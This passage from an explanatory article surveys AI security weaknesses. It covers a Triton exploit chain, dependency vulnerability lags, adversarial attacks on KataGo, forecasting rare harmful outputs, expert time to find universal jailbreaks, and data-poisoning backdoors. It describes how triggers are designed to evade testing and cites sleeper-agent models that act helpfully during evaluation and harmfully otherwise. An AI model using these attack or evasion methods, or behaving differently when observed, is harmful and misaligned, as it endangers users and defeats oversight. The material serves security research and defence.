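Lumelsky does not say when the faulty code entered each project, so how long it stayed hidden is unknown. But anyone who read Meta's fix closely could learn which function to search for in other projects. The flaw remained in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM for about seven more months, and SGLang still had no complete fix after a year. A copied file does not automatically receive later corrections to the original, so the flaw remains in each copy until someone fixes that copy.

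Copying may not explain every case. The Hacker News (2025) traced the problem back to Meta's framework, but Lumelsky's specific evidence of copying concerns SGLang and Max Server. Teams could also have made the same mistake independently, because the function is convenient and, as Lumelsky notes, its documentation rarely warns of the danger. AI coding tools may repeat the unsafe pattern because it is common in real code.

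The practical danger is also uncertain. Oligo, which sells a product for detecting such attacks, found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, so most of the connections may have been unrelated to the vulnerable engines. Meta's flaw has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so an organisation that patches the highest scores first could have treated it as urgent or left it for later, depending on which score it used.

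### How small leaks add up to a takeover

Several minor flaws can combine into a serious one. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, describes such a combination in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. Triton can run models from many frameworks, with a separate component for each. The component for Python models has two processes, one that receives requests and one that runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, an area that both can open by name. The name is long and unique, so an outsider would struggle to guess it.

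The first flaw was that when an attacker sent a large, specially prepared request, Triton returned an error message that included the full name of this private memory area.

The second flaw was in a feature meant to save time by letting users share memory with Triton instead of sending a lot of data over the network. A user gives Triton the name of a shared memory area, and Triton reads inputs from it and writes outputs to it. Triton did not check whether the area belonged to the user. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name and use normal requests to read and change the component's private memory.

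That memory also contained internal control data, including the addresses of other parts of memory and a queue of messages between the two processes. An attacker who changed this data might be able to make the server run code of their choice. Wiz outlined this last step but withheld the technical details.

Someone who reviewed the flaws separately might have put off fixing both, because the wordy error message looks trivial and the missing check is hard to exploit without the secret name.

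Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, 81 days later. It is much harder to tell how long the flaws had been hidden before the report. OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists "0" as the version that introduced the flaw, which means every version before the fix is marked as affected. This is a default value, so it doesn't show that the flaw was in the first release.

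### How long flaws in the packages stay hidden

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how long flaws in the packages under language models stay hidden. They collected the code of 52 open-source models and identified 482 packages it used. Snyk, a company that maintains a vulnerability database, listed 890 vulnerabilities in those packages. For each one, the researchers measured the time from the release of the earliest affected version to the day the vulnerability became public on Snyk. The median was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general.

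They also examined how the models' developers dealt with these flaws. Of the 33 models whose code listed the package versions it needed, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. (Elsewhere, the paper counts only 30 models with such lists.) Only nine of the 52 projects (17.3%) had merged code changes that dealt with vulnerabilities. Of those 100 changes, 79 updated a package. The median update came 11 days after the release of a safe version, and the slowest took 502 days.

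The comparison between 56.2 and 39 months is weak evidence that flaws stay hidden longer in AI software. The 39-month figure comes from *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages* (Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, 2023). These researchers also counted from the earliest affected release, so their lifetimes can be too long for the same reason as GitHub's. For example, Snyk listed a buffer overflow in Pillow, an image-processing package, as affecting every version before 6.2.2, so the researchers dated it to version 1.0.0. This method exaggerates lifetimes most in packages with long histories, and the vulnerable packages in Liu and colleagues' study had a median of 155 versions, compared with 40 in the older study.

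The two studies also used different end dates. Liu and colleagues counted until Snyk published the flaw, while Alfadel and colleagues counted until the discovery date Snyk gave. In the Pillow example, these dates were only a week apart, so the choice of date probably explains little of the 17-month difference.

The sample is a bigger problem because much of it isn't AI software. It includes 94 packages from Python's standard library, which serves every kind of program. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, so the median mostly reflects their histories. Of the three, only TensorFlow is AI software; Django is for building websites and Ansible is for configuring servers. A single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws, enough to cause a sharp drop in the survival curve for that group. Critical flaws became public soonest in the newer study but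 took longest to discover in the older one.

Alfadel and colleagues' data also end in June 2021, four years before the newer study came out, and the typical lag among known flaws tends to grow as packages age. Median lags in other studies of ordinary packages also vary widely. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (2021) gives a median of 37 months for an earlier set of 550 Python vulnerability reports. For npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, Alfadel and colleagues cite a median of 26 months, but *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) found a median of about 71 months.

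| Study | Packages | Median from first affected release |
|---|---|---|
| Alfadel and colleagues | Python in general | 39 months to discovery |
| Liu and colleagues | Python packages used by language models | 56.2 months to disclosure |
| Robinson and colleagues | JavaScript in general | About 71 months to publication |

The 71-month figure may be higher than is typical, because Robinson and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities in the versions that current packages still rely on, which could favour flaws that affected many versions. Even so, it shows that a median of almost five years is not unique to AI. Flaws in the packages that language models run on probably go unreported for years, but there is little reason to think they stay hidden much longer than flaws in other software.

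The 75.8% figure includes any model whose allowed range of package versions contained a vulnerable one, even though a new installation might use a later, safe version. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's code may never use the faulty part of a package. Many of the models were several years old, and a public code repository may differ from the software that a company runs. The 17.3% figure could be too low, because the researchers searched for changes that mentioned words such as "security" or "vulnerability" and would have missed routine package updates that gave no reason.

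### Why the counts are rising

Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, or 4.4% of all records published that year. This was 34.6% more than in 2024, while the total for all software grew by 17.9%. Their definition is broad enough that just over half of the AI-related records since 2018 concern GPUs, other hardware and the accompanying software.

The security company Kaspersky reported a much steeper rise. According to EngineerIT's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*, Kaspersky counted 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies fewer than 100 in the earlier quarter, whereas Girnus and colleagues' total averages more than 500 a quarter. Kaspersky seems to have used a narrower definition, so the two counts do not form a single trend.

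CVE records for all kinds of software have also increased rapidly. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows 17,223 in November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier. But the overall number rose by only about 60% between the two quarters Kaspersky compared, so general growth cannot explain a tenfold increase for AI services.

The number of recorded flaws can rise because people search more thoroughly, even if programmers aren't making more mistakes. In 2021, AI-related records rose from 194 to 539, mainly because Google systematically audited TensorFlow and found flaws that were already there. Before such a search, a low count can be very weak evidence that software has few flaws. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a September 2021 search of the US National Vulnerability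 Database found no CVE records for PyTorch or three other popular libraries, although the study identified 346 vulnerabilities that the four libraries' developers had already fixed. The study's broad definition of a vulnerability included memory leaks and rounding problems, so attackers may not have been able to use many of these. Similarly, Lai and colleagues identified 3,049 vulnerabilities in five frameworks that had only 443 official CVE records.

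Researchers now have more reasons to search AI software for flaws and better tools for finding them. In 2025, the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, whose targets included Triton. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI (2026) attributes at least part of that year's rise in severe vulnerabilities to easier discovery, though people may also have become more interested in looking. Record-keeping also affects the counts. The Linux project assigned CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes after it gained the right to do so in February 2024. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention.

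Some of the growth must still come from new flaws, because some of the software is new. Girnus and colleagues found no CVE records for MCP servers in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Of the vulnerabilities they classified in the code of open-source MCP servers, 42.6% showed clear signs of AI-generated code. This suggests that fast, lightly reviewed programming is adding flaws while people search for old ones, though it does not prove that people would have written safer code.

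Counting only the flaws that attackers have used avoids some of the distortion from audits and backlogs, but it misses attacks that nobody noticed. The security company VulnCheck identified 495 known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop reported that almost 6% of them, or just under 30, were in AI products.

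## Weaknesses a model learns in training

The T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from object detectors exploited a weakness in the models' weights, so there was no faulty line of code to find. Such weaknesses arise because training fits the weights to a set of examples and does not check how the model handles very different inputs.

### How training leaves gaps

Suppose that a model has to learn a rule from four examples: 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 3. One rule that fits is to return the input unchanged, *f*(*x*) = *x*. Another is:

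*g*(*x*) = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

The added term is zero for all four examples, so both rules fit them perfectly. But for an input of 5, *f* gives 5 and *g* gives 125. A developer who tested the model only on the numbers 0 to 3 could not tell which rule it had learned.

Many settings of a large model's weights fit the training examples about equally well. Training tends to find settings that also work on new inputs similar to the examples. But good results on similar inputs are weak evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar ones, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

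### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a model fail. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, models that name what a picture shows. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues described changes to pictures that were too small for people to notice but made classifiers give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues cite that work as an inspiration and note that even the best image classifiers still had the problem, although some were at least as accurate as people on ordinary pictures.

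A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes to a picture can be enough to change a classifier's output. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight of either +*w* or −*w* and adds up the results. An attacker raises the numbers with positive weights by a tiny amount *e* and lowers the others by the same amount. Every change raises the total, so it rises by 150,528*we*. If the directions of the changes were random, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically move by only √150,528 × *we*, or about 388*we*.

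The deliberate change therefore has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the same difference helps explain how a model can pass every test with blurred or grainy pictures and still misclassify pictures that an attacker has altered.

### How researchers beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues asked whether a model that performs far better than people would also be harder to attack. They chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

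KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to examine possible continuations. Users can make the program stronger by increasing the number of search steps, called visits, per move.

There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. An attacker can only make legal moves, and playing against itself should expose a program's weaknesses and train it to avoid them. Mathematicians have also proved that idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

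The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of each game so that it would not imitate its opponent. It planned ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let themselves run that network on any position but not read its weights.

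The researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they increased KataGo's visits (the amount of search it does before each move).

The researchers' first adversary needed only 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the adversary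 lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained the same way against the version of KataGo protected by the extra rule, exploited a more serious weakness and beat KataGo both with and without the rule. Its training took about 2,223 days of computing on an NVIDIA V100 chip, 14% of what KataGo's training had taken.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
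| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search reduces the danger but is not a practical solution, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once, which decides the game. KataGo could usually prevent this if it detected the threat in time, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

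Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so its success against KataGo came from a specific weakness in KataGo and not from better Go. To look for that weakness inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal calculations for a position with a ring and for one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The calculations were similar up to the 25th layer and then diverged sharply in a few parts of the 26th. The difference suggested where the network handles rings, but it did not identify a faulty weight to correct.

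### From one program to many

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These percentages are low partly because the adversary still chose its moves based on how KataGo would reply, and the other programs often replied differently.

A person could adapt better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people later used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

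The weakness is much easier to exploit than the computing power used to find it suggests. Finding the trick also took specialist skills, but afterwards a strong player could learn it from game records. An attacker can also develop an attack on a program that anyone can download and then use it on a private one that has the same weakness.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of its weaknesses. But a player who had found the trap and kept quiet would have left little evidence beyond some surprising wins, so nobody can be sure Wang and colleagues were first. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier self-taught program, and won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

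### Defences that worked until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions where the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days against defended networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. It still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

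The extra training had made KataGo harder to beat, so Wang and colleagues thought that much more of it might eventually make the attack impractical. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this on newer networks with more than twice as much defensive training. They also trained their own version through nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. They then trained a new adversary that had not taken part in these rounds.

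| KataGo version | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Free-stones trick | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, by the separate adversary | 512 | 81% |

KataGo had been trained against one known trap but was still vulnerable to the free-stones trick, which was new and unrelated. It gave up two stones to set up a recapture of one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. The network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, and the sacrifice would not have helped even without the rule.

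The variants of the ring are perhaps more troubling. KataGo usually beat the exact adversaries it had trained against, winning over 95% of games with enough search, but it lost again to rings of a different shape or size. People handle the variants about equally easily because they recognise the general idea, which KataGo does not seem to have learned from thousands of examples.

The separate adversary also used fairly little computation, less than 5% as much as the defended version it beat. Training the adversary took much more computation when KataGo searched more deeply, so the defence had some value.

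Tseng and colleagues tested whether the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. The network processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. They built a professional-strength Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always plays a copy of itself encounters only the positions that two such players produce, and both players can keep making the same misjudgement without either ever exploiting it.

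### The arithmetic of rare failures

Developers usually test a model on a sample of inputs and count the failures. For a rare weakness, this is nearly hopeless. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of random queries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* tests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *Np*, when *Np* is small

If a model fails on one query in a billion, 10,000 tests have about a 0.001% chance of revealing the failure. After release, a service that handles a million queries a day would take 1,000 days on average to produce its first failure, while one that handles a billion would produce about one failure a day.

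A clean test can also miss rare failures. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. A model that handles a million queries a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day.

These figures assume that queries arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose a model fails only when 30 yes-or-no features of the input all have the right values. There are 2^30 combinations, so a random input has about one chance in a billion of causing the failure. But if each correct feature makes the failure slightly more likely, and the attacker can measure the difference, the attacker can start with any input, change one feature at a time and keep each change that helps. This search takes at most 31 measurements.

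Real attacks lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on how much feedback the attacker gets. Playing early versions of KataGo showed the adversary which moves were bringing it closer to a win. Against the full-strength program, it would have lost almost every attempt and received little of this feedback.

Attackers can also succeed by repeating a prompt that rarely works. If a prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance. The same prompt would probably look harmless in a small test.

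### Forecasting failures from small tests

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models.

Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by sampling many answers to the same query, or calculate it directly if they only want the probability of one exact answer. By this measure, a query that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 counts as more dangerous than one it refuses even more consistently, although the model would pass an ordinary test on both.

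The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small values, suggests that the highest scores should often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds, the line corresponds to

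−log *Q*(*n*) = *K* × *n*^(−*k*)

where the researchers estimate *K* and *k* from the test. With made-up measurements for 100 and 1,000 queries, the forecast would look like this:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |
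| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no bad answers. But according to the forecast, a million queries would likely include one that produces a bad answer about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and they used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. Overestimating risk is better than underestimating it in a safety test, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler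 method that fitted a standard bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

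The method has important limits. The line is fitted to only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue, but nobody has confirmed it at that scale. Most importantly, they assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

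The KataGo case shows how serious that last limit is. Someone could perhaps have used a sample of KataGo's games against ordinary opponents to forecast its worst result against a million more of them. But the adversary was a different kind of opponent, and ordinary games might have contained no hint of what it would do. Backdoors would be similarly hard to forecast, because ordinary queries would not contain their triggers.

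OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another kind of forecast, based on real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write a new final reply to past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Automatic graders then checked the new replies for violations of the company's rules. From the results, OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the rule on harassment. To test the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual behavior. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems.

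This method avoids artificial test questions and predicts well what ordinary users will encounter, but it is much worse at predicting attacks that people invent after the release. OpenAI searched for those deliberately, with automated attacks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single NVIDIA A100 chip.

### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

OpenAI was searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. A developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests by showing it many examples of them with good refusals. As with KataGo's rings, the model may learn to handle those examples without learning the general idea. It can then answer a request in an unusual form that it would refuse in plain form. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, so an attacker needs to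 find it only once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as they would have without safeguards.

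An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got one leading system to answer questions about biological weapons and similar misuse. Finding one for another leading system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

Part of the difference is that the experts used an already public technique in the 10-minute case but had to invent a new one in the seven-hour case. The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

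More capable models were not reliably safer. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (*R*² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation). A company's effort on its defences seemed to matter much more. This agrees with the Go results, where superhuman systems still made elementary mistakes.

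The cost of getting past a model's safeguards also varies from model to model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, which also took part in the KataGo studies, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up under the same conditions.

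Developers also report progress in training models to refuse. According to OpenAI, its newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages measure only the models' own refusals. The finished products also have separate filters that monitor conversations, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's tests despite its modest score in OpenAI's.

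The improvement from 59% to 91.5% is large, but a model's score on a company's existing set of attacks could rise faster than its resistance to attacks that nobody has tried. KataGo's defences raised its score against the original adversary to nearly perfect, but a newly trained adversary then beat it.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak may matter less as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

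### When a learned weakness began

It is hard to tell when a learned weakness began, so its discovery lag is hard to measure. Training changes all of a model's weights a little at a time, and no single change creates the weakness.

KataGo offers unusually good evidence because its developers published copies of the network from throughout its training. Wang and colleagues found that the ring adversary also beat a copy from about a quarter of the way through, but had much less success against an earlier one. The form of the weakness that this adversary exploited had therefore probably developed by the time of the later copy, but a different adversary might have found a ring that worked against the earlier network too.

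An analyst could also choose a much earlier date. Several independently developed programs had the same weakness, and if Tseng and colleagues are right to suspect self-play, it began with a choice of training method made before KataGo existed. That date is more useful to someone who wants to prevent the next such weakness, but KataGo's users were exposed only from the day they began to run an affected version.

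The end of the hidden period can be just as uncertain, because it depends on whether related attacks count as one flaw or several. If all the ring attacks exploit one flaw, KataGo's developers have known about it since 2022, and the later attacks only show that they had not fixed it. If each variant is a separate flaw, every retrained network starts a new, short hidden period, which ends when someone trains an adversary that can beat it.

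Some jailbreaks have no hidden period. The technique that the UK institute's experts applied in 10 minutes was public before they tested the system, and possibly before the developer finished training the model. In that case, its discovery lag would be zero or negative, yet the system was one of the easiest to attack.

For weaknesses like these, the effort needed to find a working attack is more informative than their age. Researchers already measure it in expert hours, dollars or a share of the model's training budget. Unlike the date a weakness was introduced, this effort can change after release even if the weights stay the same. Someone with a better automated search may need much less time to break a model that resisted an expert for seven hours in 2025.

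## Weaknesses planted on purpose

KataGo's blind spot was unintentional, but an attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a hidden weakness, or backdoor, on purpose and choose the trigger that sets it off. The trigger is often a rare string of characters, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also describes triggers based on writing style or sentence structure. In one case cited by *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples.

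An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering examples in the data a model will learn from. This requires no access to the model itself. Someone who trains a model for a customer, or who passes on an altered copy, can also plant a backdoor directly in the weights.

### How a model learns a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made a language model answer harmful questions when they were followed by a trigger. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of example: ordinary instructions with good answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. The last two kinds were equal in number, and the model could do well on both only by answering harmful questions when the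 trigger was present and refusing them otherwise.

A toy model shows why its other behaviour need not change. Suppose that a model gives each question a score and answers if the score is high enough:

*s* = *ax* + *bt*

Here *x* measures something about the question, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts *a* and *b* to reduce the model's errors. In a clean example *t* is 0, so *b* doesn't affect the score. Only the poisoned examples change *b*, and they increase it. The model then handles clean questions much as before, but the trigger adds *b* to the score and makes the model answer.

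In this toy model, extra clean data does not weaken the backdoor, because even a billion examples with *t* = 0 do not change *b*. Real models use the same weights for many purposes, so clean training can disturb a backdoor, though perhaps slowly.

### The attacker's head start

An attacker who plants a flaw can use it from release until the defender finds it, but an accidental flaw has to be discovered first. If an attacker finds an accidental flaw three years after release and the defender finds it after five, the attacker has two years to use it. An attacker who had planted the same flaw would have all five.

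Someone who poisons public web pages knows slightly less, because the developer may never have collected those pages or later training may have removed the backdoor. Once the model is available, the attacker can check whether the backdoor works by typing the trigger. The defender cannot run the same test without knowing the trigger.

A backdoor also meets most of the three-part test for a weaponizable flaw by design, because the attacker chose an effect worth having. The attacker still has to get the trigger into the model's input, which is easy with a public chatbot but may be hard with a model that only a bank's staff can use.

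### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that its trigger is three particular tokens in a row. The number of possible sequences is:

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

A tester who could try a million three-token sequences a second would need about four years to try them all. A more realistic test might use 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, which contain about ten million overlapping three-token sequences. If the tokens were random, the test would have about a 1 in 12.5 million chance of including the trigger.

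Searching for the trigger by improving an input one change at a time may not help either, because a well-made backdoor gives little feedback on near misses. When Souly and colleagues tested triggers similar to the real one, the models mostly behaved normally.

Real triggers can be much easier to find than this arithmetic suggests, because natural text is far from random. Most three-token sequences almost never occur, but a common phrase may occur once in every million tokens, so a ten-million-token test would include it about ten times. An attacker can make accidental discovery less likely by using a meaningless string. However, the attacker then has to insert the string, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that such strings can look out of place and give the attack away. A company's name would go unnoticed and would activate the backdoor in other people's prompts, but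 it would also activate it in any test that mentioned the company.

Some backdoors respond to more than the intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers from backdoored models, wherever in the prompt they appeared. If 100 tokens would work in each of the three positions, one sequence in 125 million would activate the backdoor, a million times as many as if only one token worked in each. The paper's finding seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' results for similar triggers. The two studies used different attacks and different substitutes, so how precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger probably depends on how the attacker trains it.

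Attackers can make accidental activation rarer by splitting the trigger. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads several trigger tokens across the prompt and works only if all are present. Attackers can also use a condition that testers are unlikely to vary, such as the date, so thousands of sensible test questions could miss the flaw. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites the "sleeper agent" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the prompt gave a particular year.

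### The 250-document study

Before October 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Larger models train on more text, so 0.1% of a large model's data is more than anyone could realistically plant. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether the percentage matters.

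The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

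Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger and writing normally otherwise. The researchers could measure this without further training using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They gave each model 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

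The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model learned the backdoor at least as well as the smallest, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text. In Anthropic's published graphs, the 600-million-parameter model learned it most slowly and showed the weakest effect.

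Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

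In the fine-tuning experiment with harmful questions, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

This is good evidence against measuring the danger as a percentage of the training data, but the number 250 applies only to a narrow case. The study's models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the 250-document attack only made them produce gibberish. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that write unsafe code or bypass safeguards. The fine-tuning experiment got past a model's safeguards, but an attacker would have to get examples into a much smaller data set, which the developer may control closely.

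The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Earlier evidence is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors survived, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they planted theirs after the original training.

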